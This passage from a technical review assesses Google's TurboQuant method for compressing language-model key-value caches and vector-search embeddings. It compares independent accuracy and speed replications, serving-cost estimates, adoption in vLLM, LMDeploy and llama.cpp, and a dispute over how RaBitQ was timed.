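The first three scores are within a standard deviation of one another, and 4bit_nc is not far behind. Most of the loss comes from removing one bit from the keys, the only change between 4bit_nc and k3v4_nc, which lowers the score by almost nine points. Removing a bit from the values as well lowers it by another two. This fits the earlier point that softmax can amplify errors in keys, while errors in values partly average out. vLLM's simplified treatment of values can't explain the larger drop, since only the keys changed and vLLM uses TurboQuant's rotation and centroids for them.

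On Llama-3.3-70B, k8v4 and 4bit_nc both scored about 52, compared with 48.6 for k3v4_nc and 50.3 for 3bit_nc. 3-bit values shouldn't do better than the 4-bit values in k3v4_nc, so a two-point difference in this test is probably noise. But at 64,000 tokens, the 3-bit keys lowered scores by up to 8 points.

The reasoning tests required long answers. AIME25 has 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, MATH500 has easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming tasks. The researchers repeated each test five or ten times because the models pick their words partly at random.

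Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking kept over 98% of its average score with FP8 and k8v4, and 96% with 4bit_nc. With 3-bit keys, it lost up to about 20 points on the hard mathematics and coding tests. On AIME25, 20 points is six of the 30 problems. It lost about 4 points even on MATH500. MiniMax-M2.7, the largest of the four models, lost less, with drops of up to 8 points on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench.

The 3-bit variant doesn't reach a sixfold saving either. On the Qwen model it fits about 3.7 times as many tokens into memory as BF16. Some of the shortfall comes from the extra constants, and some comes from vLLM leaving the first two and last two of the model's 48 layers uncompressed.

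### The test by RaBitQ's developers

Gao and colleagues repeated both of Google's cache experiments in April 2026, using the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. Some of them created RaBitQ, and they are in a public dispute with Google's authors, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they took some care to be fair. They published their code, ran both methods in the same program so that only the quantizer differed, and used TurboQuant's MSE version, which tends to do better on caches.

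The independent testers started from PyTorch code on the TurboQuant paper's OpenReview page, but the code didn't run. It relied on GPU code that Google's authors hadn't published, it never set up compression for values, and a bug kept it from compressing newly written tokens. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the paper's scores came from a working version of this code.

For the keys, Gao and colleagues used the TurboQuant paper's split between outlier and regular channels. They also counted two 16-bit scale factors per key, which brought the total to exactly 2.5 bits per number. Their 3.5-bit setting used one more bit for every channel. Both settings used only 2 bits for the values, so the whole cache was smaller than it would be at 2.5 or 3.5 bits per number.

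These are their scores for finding a sentence in texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens:

| Bits for keys | Uncompressed | RaBitQ | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.962 |
| 2.5 | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.709 |

On LongBench-E at 3.5 bits, the two methods scored about the same, close to the uncompressed average of 50.39. This is some of the best support for Google's claim that compression to 3.5 bits does not reduce quality, because it comes from critics who used fewer bits for the values.

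At 2.5 bits, TurboQuant averaged 47.78 and RaBitQ 48.64. TurboQuant's loss of 2.6 points is about four times what Zandieh and colleagues reported, though the 2-bit values may account for part of the difference. On a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, TurboQuant scored 51.80 and RaBitQ 52.60.

The needle score of 0.709 is more striking. TurboQuant averaged 0.898 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 0.615 on longer ones. This score makes the blog post's sixfold claim harder to believe, though it doesn't contradict the paper's needle result, which was at fourfold compression.

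One possible reason for TurboQuant's failures is that it shrinks inner products, an error that RaBitQ's estimator corrects. At 2 to 3 bits, TurboQuant's MSE version makes scores about 3% to 12% too small. If the needle's score is 10 points above those of the other tokens, its weight relative to theirs falls by a factor of between 1.4 and 3.2. This matters more as the number of other tokens grows. Repeating the test with a scale factor added to TurboQuant would show how much of the gap the shrinkage explains.

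### Other attempts to replicate the results

Tim Dettmers (2026), a researcher known for work on quantizing language models, wrote in May that he and other researchers could not replicate the TurboQuant paper. He called TurboQuant "not a competitive method nor a good benchmark". He gave no scores or settings, so it is unclear which result failed to replicate or by how much.

Other tests were more favorable. A developer who wrote TurboQuant from scratch for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, reported in dejan.ai's *TurboQuant: From Paper to Triton Kernel in One Session* that Google's claims held up. *UltraQuant*, which adapts the centroids to real keys, scored 99.38 on RULER at 4 bits, the same as BF16. *Read What Matters* promotes a rival method, but its results on question answering show no consistent advantage over TurboQuant. This is some evidence in TurboQuant's favor, since researchers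 don't usually volunteer such results about a competitor.

Agrawal and Mayer (2026), in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, had no method of their own to promote. They ran a community version of TurboQuant and the official KIVI code on six LongBench tasks. The table gives the averages for the five tasks that involve answering questions:

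| Method | Compression measured on Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 58.3 | 52.9 |
| KIVI, 4 bits | 3.2 | 58.9 | 54.3 |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 3.8 | 58.1 | 52.5 |
| TurboQuant, 3.25 bits | 4.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | about 5.2 | 57.8 | 53.7 |

At 4 bits, TurboQuant again lost almost no accuracy. But at 3.25 bits, it scored lower on both models than 2-bit KIVI, which used a smaller cache. In Google's tests, TurboQuant had beaten KIVI at low bit-widths.

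On the sixth task, summarizing news articles, however, scores with TurboQuant fell from about 27 to 16. Agrawal and Mayer attribute the drop to small errors adding up across all tokens, but that seems unlikely to be the main cause. Rounding errors should shrink when each number gets more bits, yet the scores were almost the same at 3.25 and 4 bits, and on both models. In Google's own tests, summarization scores fell by less than two points at 2.5 bits. A fault in how the community code handles long outputs would fit these results better. Each run took three to four days, so the researchers did each one only once.

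### Why the results differ from Google's

Google's critics tend to use harder tasks, longer texts, longer answers, other models and other code, often all at once. A test by the Chinese company Tencent helps to separate some of these. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D-Quant*, ran six kinds of cache on the same two models and the same two benchmarks. Their version of TurboQuant resembles vLLM's, with Lloyd-Max centroids for keys and an evenly spaced grid for values, but it uses only 2.19 bits per number. These are the RULER scores:

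| Method | Bits | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, 128K tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 87.3 | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.4 |
| D-Quant | 2.26 | 86.5 | 70.9 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| OScaR | 2.26 | 78.1 | 57.1 | 85.0 | 66.2 |
| QuaRot | 2.25 | 79.2 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 38.2 |
| KIVI | 2.25 | 65.9 | 33.8 | 74.4 | 51.9 |
| TurboQuant | 2.19 | 54.5 | 21.2 | 77.8 | 53.8 |

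The measured loss of accuracy depends on the benchmark. With the same code and number of bits, TurboQuant lowered Llama's score by 6% on LongBench-E and 13% on RULER, and Qwen's by 12% and 38%. Google's paper relied on LongBench-E and a simple needle test, which would have missed much of this damage.

On Llama, the gap between TurboQuant and BF16 on RULER also grew with text length, from 5 points at 4,000 tokens to 23 at 128,000. Kurtić and colleagues saw the same pattern in their retrieval test and suggested that errors accumulate with length. Another possible reason is that longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens, which can draw attention away from the right one.

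The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. TurboQuant came last of the six methods on Qwen but beat KIVI and QuaRot on Llama. Google tested no Qwen models, which made TurboQuant look better, intentionally or not.

Su and colleagues offer a likely explanation for Qwen's poor results. They found that Qwen3-8B's keys share a large component, which rotation spreads out but doesn't remove. When each number was rounded to one of eight values, the squared error of the rotated keys was 2.45% of their squared length. Subtracting the shared component first reduced the error to 0.48%.

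For example, suppose each key is the sum of a shared vector of length 4 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that is specific to that key. The shared vector adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't affect the softmax weights. But it raises the key's squared length from 1 to 17, and TurboQuant's expected error at 2 bits is 11.7% of the squared length. The expected error is therefore about 2, which is twice the squared length of the part that does affect the weights. Without the shared vector, the error would be about 0.12.

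Balın found a similar offset among neighbouring tokens while developing SealKV. Subtracting the offset raised the scores of three existing quantizers by up to 32 points in a retrieval test on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some of TurboQuant's worst results may therefore be fairly simple to fix. The server would have to store the offset, but many tokens can share one copy.

The effect of compression on long answers is harder to assess. The drops of up to 20 points in Red Hat's reasoning tests are consistent with errors building up as the model reads its own compressed tokens. But the problems that need the longest answers are also the hardest, so a small loss of ability might lower scores on AIME25 and not on MATH500, even without any build-up. Compressing only the prompt in one run and only the answer in another, with the same questions, could separate the two explanations, but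 none of these tests did that.

The evidence also can't isolate the effect of vLLM's changes to the algorithm. vLLM doesn't give extra bits to outlier channels, which probably makes it less accurate at 3 bits. But it corrects the length of decoded vectors and leaves four layers uncompressed, which should help. A direct comparison would need to run Google's version and vLLM's on the same model and test, with the same total memory. The results from RaBitQ's developers suggest that giving outlier channels extra bits isn't enough to make TurboQuant accurate at 2.5 bits, though their test used 2-bit values, which made it harsher than Google's.

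### Methods that reach a sixfold saving

In *Kitty*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that 4-bit caches preserve accuracy but 2-bit caches often reduce it, especially for reasoning over long contexts. Much of the research in 2026 tried to make 2-bit caches as accurate as 4-bit ones, and some newer methods seem to have come close.

D-Quant, the Tencent method in the table above, uses shorter codes for the levels that occur most often. It gains more from this than the 5% or so that TurboQuant would, because its evenly spaced levels run from the smallest number in each vector to the largest. Few numbers land on the outer levels, so those can have long codes. Keys use eight levels but only 2.68 bits per number, and values use six levels and 1.84 bits. If the codes for a vector don't fit in their fixed space, the program moves a few numbers to neighbouring levels with shorter codes.

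D-Quant also subtracts the common part of the keys before rounding, and TurboQuant doesn't. The comparison therefore can't show how much of D-Quant's lead comes from this subtraction and how much from better coding.

SealKV, from December 2026, uses trellis coding, in which the allowed values for each number depend on the codes chosen for the numbers before it. The program searches for the sequence of codes with the smallest total error, instead of rounding each number separately as TurboQuant does. Balın reports practically no loss at 3 bits and above. At 2 bits the cache is 6.6 times smaller, and the smallest loss was 0.37 points, on Qwen3-14B. That would roughly match what Google advertised for TurboQuant, although losses on other models may be larger.

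Nvidia's KVTC compresses much further but serves a different purpose, compact storage. Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025), in *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*, run sample texts through a model and find the directions in which its keys and values vary most, across many layers and heads at once. KVTC spends most of its bits on those directions and none on many of the others. TurboQuant's random rotation hides this kind of structure. Calibrating KVTC for a model with 12 billion parameters takes less than ten minutes on an H100.

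The server decompresses a KVTC cache before the model writes its next answer, so KVTC saves space while a conversation is idle or when the server moves the cache elsewhere, but not while the model is writing. To see whether repeated compression does harm, the researchers compressed and decompressed the cache every 16 tokens in their tests, leaving only the first four tokens and about the last 128 uncompressed. They did not compare KVTC with TurboQuant.

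| Method | Model | Size of compressed cache | Test | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Quant | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.96 bits | RULER | 89.7 | 87.3 |
| KVTC | Llama 3.1 8B | 18 to 22 times smaller | Key-value retrieval | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| KVTC | Qwen 2.5 R1 7B | 9 to 11 times smaller | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| KVTC | Qwen 2.5 R1 7B | 18 to 21 times smaller | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 31.6 |

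The two rows for Qwen 2.5 R1 7B show again that the effect of compression depends on the task. At about twentyfold compression, KVTC hardly affected Llama's retrieval but lowered the programming score of Qwen, a reasoning model, by five points.

The developers of these methods ran the tests themselves, and they had as much reason as Google to choose favourable ones. Long texts remain difficult for some new 2-bit methods. *WUSH-KV* (2026), which fits its transformation to the data instead of choosing it at random, scored 97 on RULER's needle tasks with Qwen3-8B at 4,000 tokens, but 57 at 128,000.

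## Speed, cost and context length on real servers

A server that compresses its cache can hold longer conversations, serve more users at once or use fewer chips. But TurboQuant usually makes a model write more slowly than an ordinary cache does, and the eightfold speedup in Google's blog post applies to only one step of the work. In most tests, FP8 was the better choice, although it only halves the cache's size. TurboQuant did better when even an FP8 cache was too big for the available memory.

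### What a smaller cache saves

On a chip with 80 GB of memory, Llama-3.1-8B's weights take up about 15 GiB, leaving an assumed 60 GiB for caches. Each token adds 128 KiB of BF16 cache. The table includes vLLM's 4-bit variant, which shrinks the cache by a factor of 3.8 in most layers but leaves the first two and last two uncompressed. Because those four are among only 32 layers, the whole cache shrinks by a factor of 2.8.

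| Cache format | Weights and one cache, 8,000 tokens | Weights and one cache, 128,000 tokens | Users that fit, 8,000 tokens each | Users that fit, 128,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16.0 GiB | 30.6 GiB | 61 | 3 |
| FP8 | 15.5 GiB | 22.8 GiB | 122 | 7 |
| vLLM's 4bit_nc | 15.3 GiB | 20.5 GiB | 173 | 10 |
| Sixfold compression | 15.2 GiB | 17.6 GiB | 368 | 23 |

For one user with 8,000 tokens, sixfold compression reduces total memory by only 5%, because the model's weights take up nearly all of it. At 128,000 tokens, the reduction is more than 40%. Keeping 20 conversations of that length in memory would take seven chips with BF16, three with FP8 and one with sixfold compression.

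Fitting six times as many conversations onto a chip doesn't cut the cost of each answer to a sixth, because the server must first process the prompt, and compressing the cache doesn't reduce that work. For a 128,000-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B needs about 6.3 million billion operations, which would take an H100 at least 6.4 seconds at its theoretical peak speed.

Compression can reduce the time spent on writing. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, timed this model on an H100 with one user and a BF16 cache. With $n$ tokens in the cache, the time for each new token was about

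$$6.44 + 0.0437\times\frac{n}{1000}\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The first number is mostly the time to read the shared weights, and the second is the time to read one user's cache. With three users at 128,000 tokens, the chip would take 23.2 milliseconds for each round of three tokens, so each 500-token answer would use 3.9 seconds of chip time. With 23 users, caches a sixth of the size and no time spent decompressing them, that would fall to 0.6 seconds. Including the time to process the prompt, chip time per answer would fall from 10.3 to 7.0 seconds, about a third.

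Real savings can be even smaller. *TriAxialKV* (2026), a paper on another low-bit cache, replayed recordings of AI agents operating a computer, with about 11,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. The server could handle 3.4 to 4.0 times as many requests at once, but its throughput rose by only 26% to 52%.

### The eightfold speedup

Zandieh and Mirrokni measured their eightfold speedup in computing attention scores by comparing 4-bit keys with 32-bit keys in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. That is about what one would expect if the time depends on how much data the chip has to fetch, since 32 bits is eight times as many as 4. But servers normally store keys in 16 bits, so by the same reasoning the speedup would be about fourfold over 16-bit keys (BF16) and twofold over 8-bit keys (FP8).

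Computing scores is also only a small part of writing a token, because the model still has to average the values and run its other layers. In the H100 measurements by Kübler and colleagues, writing a token with 128,000 tokens of context took 12.0 milliseconds, including 5.6 milliseconds for the cache. If keys account for half of the cache time, computing scores four times as fast would save 2.1 milliseconds, and the model would write about 1.2 times as fast. With 8,000 tokens of context, the gain would be 2%.

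Zandieh and Mirrokni wrote that models ran faster with TurboQuant than without it and that the method "incurs negligible runtime overhead". They published no timings of a whole model to support this.

### Why whole models often run slower

Before a chip can compute attention with TurboQuant's codes, it has to extract a few bits from a packed byte for each number, look up the centroid and convert it to BF16. This work grows with the number of tokens in the cache, as does the memory saved. FP8 avoids these steps because recent chips can multiply 8-bit numbers directly, so vLLM runs the attention computation itself in FP8.

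The rotation seems to matter less for speed. *SAW-INT4* (2026) compared 4-bit caches with and without it on H100s. Skipping the rotation made the compression step faster when timed alone, but made little difference to the speed of the complete server. However, Agrawal and Mayer ran community code that includes the one-bit correction and found that the transformation and correction steps together slowed the system down.

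The Red Hat researchers who tested accuracy for vLLM also measured speed, using Qwen3-30B on two H100s and Llama-3.3-70B on four. FP8 matched the throughput of BF16 on both models. With TurboQuant, throughput was 73% to 80% of BF16's on Qwen and 66% to 75% on Llama. The 3-bit variant, which shrinks the cache most, was the slowest. Requests took about 10% to 60% longer to complete with TurboQuant on Qwen and 10% to 68% longer on Llama. On Llama, the slowdown tended to get worse as the server handled more requests at once, which is when a small cache should be most useful.

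These tests used prompts of 256 to 4,096 tokens, so they don't show how fast TurboQuant is at the longer contexts for which people want to compress the cache. At those lengths, TurboQuant would save more memory but would also have more codes to decode.

*INT4/INT8 KV Cache*, from the documentation of LMDeploy, another open-source serving program, reports a much smaller loss. LMDeploy's version of TurboQuant made the cache about five times smaller and lowered throughput by 7.3% on an H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. However, the published token rates imply conversations of only about 220 input tokens and 200 output tokens. Attention over such a short cache takes little time, so even slow code would have lowered throughput only slightly.

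### How much better code helps

AMD's engineers found that the open-source code caused much of the slowdown. They ran MiniMax-M2.5, a large open model, on two AMD MI355X chips with 64 simultaneous requests and prompts of 8,000 tokens. The open-source version reached 32% of BF16 throughput, and the engineers' fastest rewrite reached 95%.

The original code fetched the same keys and values again for each query head, although several heads share them. The new code fetches them once for the whole group. Each byte contains two 4-bit codes, so the engineers prepared a table with both decoded values for each of the 256 possible bytes, which halves the number of lookups. They also moved more of the arithmetic to the chip's matrix units.

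With 32,000-token prompts, this version had 16% higher throughput than BF16, so a compressed cache can speed up a server when contexts are long enough. FP8's throughput was 38% higher than BF16's.

*UltraQuant* caught up with FP8 on the same model and chips by switching the cache to FP4, a 4-bit number format that the chip can multiply directly, so the server no longer needs to look up centroids. Throughput was 1.38 times BF16's, compared with 1.37 times for FP8, and the cache took up half as much space as in FP8. On chips with FP4 hardware, TurboQuant's theoretically best centroids may not be worth the time it takes to decode them.

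### When memory runs out

Slower code can still give users a faster answer if it keeps their requests out of a queue. In another test for vLLM, the Red Hat researchers sent 300 requests to Llama-3.3-70B at once. With BF16, the server ran out of cache memory and had to make new requests wait. The 99th-percentile wait for the first token was about 17 seconds with BF16, under 3.5 seconds with every TurboQuant variant and about 1.3 seconds with FP8.

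TurboQuant started answering at least five times as fast as BF16, but then took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to generate each token. FP8 did better on both measures, since halving the cache was enough to relieve the memory shortage. Qwen left more memory free, so there was no shortage, and TurboQuant only made users wait longer.

TurboQuant's best results come from workloads that overflow an FP8 cache, such as agents. At every step, an agent sends the model its whole history with a little new material at the end. If the server still has the cache for that history, it can skip processing most of the prompt, which is the work that compression couldn't reduce in the earlier calculation. If it has deleted the cache to make room for another user's, it must process the whole prompt again.

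AMD tested this with 100 conversations, 32 of them active at a time. Each began with about 25,000 tokens of its own text and had six rounds of 2,000 to 3,000 new tokens:

| | FP8 | TurboQuant, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 13.9 seconds | 0.89 seconds |
| Tokens per second, input and output | 17,536 | 28,539 |
| Share of cached text the server could reuse | 5.3% | 67.7% |

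AMD chose this scenario because it suits TurboQuant, and a small change in the workload could have made both caches fit. The gain came about because, with FP8, the server spent most of its time reprocessing text that it had thrown away.

Ghai Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026) later tested TurboQuant on more realistic data in *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*. They replayed 739 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with contexts of about 100,000 tokens. Their server moved caches that didn't fit on the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory and could copy them back later. With equal memory, it completed 385 requests in 20 minutes with TurboQuant and 189 with BF16. BF16 needed 256 GB of ordinary memory to complete as many requests as TurboQuant did with 68 GB.

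Ghai Rana and colleagues at AMD kept the GPU's share of the cache small so that it would overflow, then varied the amount of ordinary memory to see when TurboQuant would beat FP8. TurboQuant won with 17 and 34 GB, because the FP8 caches didn't fit and the server had to recompute them. With 68 GB both fitted, and FP8 won. TurboQuant's advantage over FP8 therefore depends on a workload whose caches fit in memory with TurboQuant but not with FP8.

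### Laptops and other small machines

A home computer serves one person, so a smaller cache mainly allows longer texts. *Open-TQ-Metal* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B on a Mac with 64 GB of memory. The weights, compressed to 4 bits, take up 39.1 GB, and a 16-bit cache for 128,000 tokens needs another 40 GB. A cache a quarter of that size would bring the total down to about 49 GB, and the model would fit. Speed hardly matters in this case, because the model could not otherwise run at that length.

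Compression can also make these machines faster. They fetch data much more slowly than server chips do, so compression can save more time. *When Quantization Is Free* (2026) found that Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, generated text faster on an Apple chip with a 4-bit cache than with a 16-bit one at every context length tested. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, the 4-bit cache was faster only for short contexts.

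The largest gain comes from a related 2-bit cache that, like TurboQuant, rotates vectors. In November 2026, *One Million Tokens in 20GB* (2026) tested it on a Mac mini with Apple's M6 chip and 32 GB of memory. At 256,000 tokens, the cache shrank from 8.2 to 1.27 GiB and speed rose from 5.1 to 17.1 tokens per second. The model could also read a million tokens within 20 GiB of total memory. Repeated rewrites of the code that decodes the cache raised speed at a million tokens from 6.7 tokens per second in the first 2-bit version to 9.5 in the last.

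Compressing the cache can also slow a model down if the code is badly arranged. *Double KV Cache Optimization on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes software that decodes the whole cache into ordinary numbers before each new token. At 32,000 tokens on an M5 Max, speed fell from 91.8 tokens per second to between 1.5 and 14. Decoding each piece of the cache as attention uses it avoids writing out the full-size cache and reading it back.

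A user who wrote early TurboQuant code for the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop machine, posted timings in the forum thread *Why Turboquant saves DGX twice*. The 3-bit version generated 35.4 tokens per second, compared with 47.8 for FP8. The answers in the test were about 150 tokens long, so unless the prompts were very long, the cache was too small for compression to save any noticeable time.

### Choosing a format

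BF16 is the safest choice when memory is plentiful, but FP8 has little downside and becomes faster than BF16 once contexts are long enough. Kübler and colleagues put the break-even point at about 7,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B with a single user on an H100. With eight users and prompts of around 20,000 tokens, FP8 raised throughput by 15%.

FP8 has had problems too. The same researchers found that H100s lost precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products. In a needle test at 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 91% with BF16 to 13% with FP8. They raised it to 89% by regularly moving partial sums into more precise storage. Companies running an old version of the software may still have the fault.

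A 4-bit TurboQuant cache makes sense when FP8 doesn't save enough memory, particularly for long conversations that the server will need again, or when a model wouldn't otherwise fit on a small machine. The user also needs a fast implementation and has to accept a small loss of accuracy. The variant with 8-bit keys has little advantage over FP8, since it shrinks the cache by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2 and runs more slowly. With 3-bit keys, the model runs more slowly and is much less accurate on hard tasks. A server with FP4 hardware may do better with a format like UltraQuant's.

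### Models that already have small caches

Compression saves less memory when a model's designers have already shrunk the cache. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's shared key-value heads reduce its cache at 128,000 tokens from 62.5 to 15.6 GiB. Sixfold compression therefore saves 13 GiB instead of 52.

Some models, including those from DeepSeek, go further with latent attention. They store one short vector per token, from which they can reconstruct the keys and values for all heads. AMD's and LMDeploy's versions of TurboQuant don't support this design. AMD gives Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, as an example of a poor fit.

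In other models, some layers use only the most recent tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has sliding-window layers that use only the last 128 tokens, so their caches soon stop growing. Kübler and colleagues found that FP8 worked best on this model when they left those layers in BF16, but throughput still rose by only 4.8%, about a third of the gain on Llama.

Hybrid models replace most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed amount of data, however long the text is. Marie (2026) calculates in *Qwen3.6-27B KV Cache Quantization in vLLM* that Qwen3.6-27B needs 17.2 GB of cache for its full context of 262,144 tokens, because only 16 of its 64 layers have an ordinary cache. The weights take up another 54 GB. Shrinking the cache to about 4.4 GB would reduce the combined memory for weights and cache by 18%, compared with about 41% if all 64 layers had an ordinary cache.

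Compression still helps such a model hold several contexts at once. After loading the weights, a 96 GB device would have room for two full-length BF16 caches or about nine compressed ones, not counting the memory the software needs. Hybrid models may also tolerate compression better. AMD found that Qwen3.5-35B, where only 10 of 40 layers have a compressible cache, stayed accurate even with 3-bit keys.

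### Who had adopted it by late 2026

Two serving programs, vLLM and LMDeploy, offer TurboQuant as an option. vLLM includes four variants in its main code. In May 2026 these worked only with models that use standard attention in every layer, but the later documentation also covers hybrid models. The Red Hat researchers still recommend FP8 compression for most users, and by July vLLM had at least two other 4-bit formats. LMDeploy's version uses 4-bit keys and 2-bit values and, unlike vLLM's, keeps the one-bit correction for keys.

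The developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, adopted only TurboQuant's rotation. Its creator, Georgi Gerganov, proposed this two days after Google's blog post, in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization* (ggerganov, 2026). He cited the "incoming flood of vibe generated PRs implementing TurboQuant", meaning code contributions that people had AI write. The change rotates queries, keys and values but still stores the cache in the program's existing formats. It became part of llama.cpp on 1 April.

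The rotation helped a good deal on its own. With Qwen3-8B and a 4-bit format, it lowered perplexity from 7.65 to 7.50, against 7.32 without compression. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and one of the 5-bit formats, perplexity fell from 61.7 to 14.1, close to the uncompressed 13.7. In one developer's test, the model generated text 7% to 12% more slowly, partly because this version used ordinary matrix multiplication for the rotation instead of the fast transform.

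A separate proposal by elusznik, *ggml : add CPU TurboQuant KV cache types (TBQ3_0 / TBQ4_0)*, would add TurboQuant's own formats to llama.cpp but was still open in April. In September, Trendshift, a site that tracks popular software projects, still showed people discussing and developing a separate community version with TurboQuant. This suggests the main program hadn't fully replaced it.

On Apple computers, users depend mostly on such independent work. vLLM's version for these machines supports TurboQuant, which shrinks the cache by a factor of 2.6 to 4.9. This doesn't work with the cache built into MLX, Apple's own machine-learning library. The million-token test on the Mac mini ran on MLX with a cache the researchers had written. Apple doesn't appear to have announced TurboQuant support in MLX.

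Google doesn't appear to have said that it uses TurboQuant in Gemini or sells it as part of its cloud service. The nearest thing to such a statement is a September report by the market research firm TrendForce, *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026). It covers a talk by Nikhil Cherian, who is responsible for Google Cloud's supply chain infrastructure, at the chip-industry trade fair SEMICON Taiwan, and relies on an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. The report presents TurboQuant as the software half of Google's answer to the memory shortage, but says only that Google had "developed" the method.

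The organizers' own description of the talk, SEMICON Taiwan's *Squeezing the Silicon*, says it will show how Google is "deploying" hardware and software together, and lists TurboQuant among the technologies covered. That wording suggests Google may be using the method somewhere, but the description names no product, model or data center where it runs. The performance figures, including the sixfold saving and the eightfold speedup, are the ones from March, so they aren't evidence of new measurements from Google's servers. The sixfold saving also doesn't quite match the description's statement that TurboQuant goes from 32 bits to 3, which would make the cache almost eleven times smaller.

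## Tests in vector search

Zandieh and colleagues also tested TurboQuant on vector search, in which software looks for documents close in meaning to a query. They reported that it gave more accurate results than two rival methods and took far less time to encode the data. TurboQuant avoids a slow training step that one rival needs, but its lead over the other, RaBitQ, disappeared when RaBitQ's developers ran both methods on the same hardware.

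### How search software compresses its vectors

An embedding model turns each document and the search query into vectors. The best matches are the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. A vector of 1,536 32-bit coordinates takes up 6,144 bytes, so 100 million documents need about 614 GB. At 4 bits per coordinate, they need about 77 GB.

Product quantization is a common way to compress these vectors. It divides each vector into short groups of coordinates and learns a separate codebook for each group from a sample of the data. At 4 bits per coordinate, a group can have two coordinates and a codebook of 256 typical pairs of values, found by k-means clustering. The program then replaces each pair in a document's vector with the 8-bit position of the nearest codebook entry.

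For each query, the software multiplies each pair of the query's coordinates by all 256 entries in that pair's codebook and keeps the results in a table. It can then score a document with 1,536 coordinates by looking up 768 numbers and adding them. Learned codebooks can use patterns in the data. If two coordinates usually rise and fall together, for example, most of the entries will lie along a line, whereas TurboQuant would spread its allowed values over a square grid.

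The drawback of product quantization is that the operator must collect a representative sample and run k-means on it before storing the first compressed vector. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) gives an example in which training took 493 of 634 seconds. If the documents later change in character, the codebooks fit them less well, and the operator may have to train new ones and re-encode everything. TurboQuant has its codebook from the start, so it can encode any vector as soon as it arrives. Product quantization can also encode new vectors promptly once trained, so TurboQuant's advantage matters most for new or fast-changing collections.

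### Google's experiment

Zandieh and colleagues tested TurboQuant on three sets of 100,000 vectors. Two sets were OpenAI embeddings of encyclopedia entries, with 1,536 and 3,072 coordinates, and the third was GloVe word vectors with 200. They compressed each set to 2 and 4 bits per coordinate and searched it with 1,000 queries, or 10,000 for GloVe. They measured how often the true best match appeared among the top $k$ results, for various values of $k$. TurboQuant beat product quantization and RaBitQ in every test.

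They also timed how long each method took to compress 100,000 vectors to 4 bits:

| Method | 200 coordinates | 1,536 coordinates | 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quantization | 37 seconds | 240 seconds | 494 seconds |
| RaBitQ | 597 seconds | 2,268 seconds | 3,957 seconds |
| TurboQuant | 0.0007 seconds | 0.0013 seconds | 0.0021 seconds |

TurboQuant's times look too short for the algorithm in the paper. Rotating 100,000 vectors of 3,072 coordinates with a full random matrix takes about 1.9 trillion multiplications and additions. The Nvidia A100 chip that Google used can perform at most 312 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, so the rotation alone should take at least 0.006 seconds, almost three times the published figure. Google may have used a fast Hadamard transform, which needs much less arithmetic, or timed the work incorrectly. GPUs work in the background, so a program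 that reads the clock without waiting for them measures only how long it took to hand over the job.

Gao and colleagues, who include RaBitQ's developers, ran Google's released code on an A100 and found it up to about 100 times slower than the published times. Even at that speed, it would compress 100,000 vectors in a fraction of a second, while product quantization takes minutes. The TurboQuant paper's claim to reduce indexing time to "virtually zero" is therefore fair for compression. But TurboQuant doesn't remove the work of building an index, such as a graph that links similar vectors, which most search software needs to avoid comparing each query with every document.

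Google's finding that TurboQuant is more accurate than product quantization is plausible for long vectors. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* compares product quantization with RaBitQ, which resembles TurboQuant, at nearly equal sizes. At the lowest bit-width, product quantization was 29.5 points more accurate on vectors with 128 coordinates and 1.9 points more accurate with 768, but 2.3 points less accurate with 1,024. The kind of data also affected the results, so these figures don't contradict Google's finding for vectors with 200 coordinates, but they make it more surprising.

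### RaBitQ on a single processor core

The RaBitQ times were measured under very different conditions. Zandieh and colleagues disclosed that RaBitQ ran on a CPU, because it had no version that could make full use of a GPU. They did not disclose that it ran on a single core, or that the program was a Python translation of RaBitQ's C++ code by Majid Daliri, the TurboQuant paper's second author. Gao, RaBitQ's first author, made both facts public in 2026. Daliri had written in an email of May 2025 that "we were using a single-core CPU instance, and multiprocessing was indeed disabled". According to Gao, the original code was public at the time and used several cores by default.

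Running translated code on a single core is a poor test of RaBitQ's speed. Gao calls the conditions deliberately unfair. The emails show that Daliri knew about the conditions by May 2025, months before the team submitted the paper to ICLR, but not that anyone chose them to make RaBitQ look slow.

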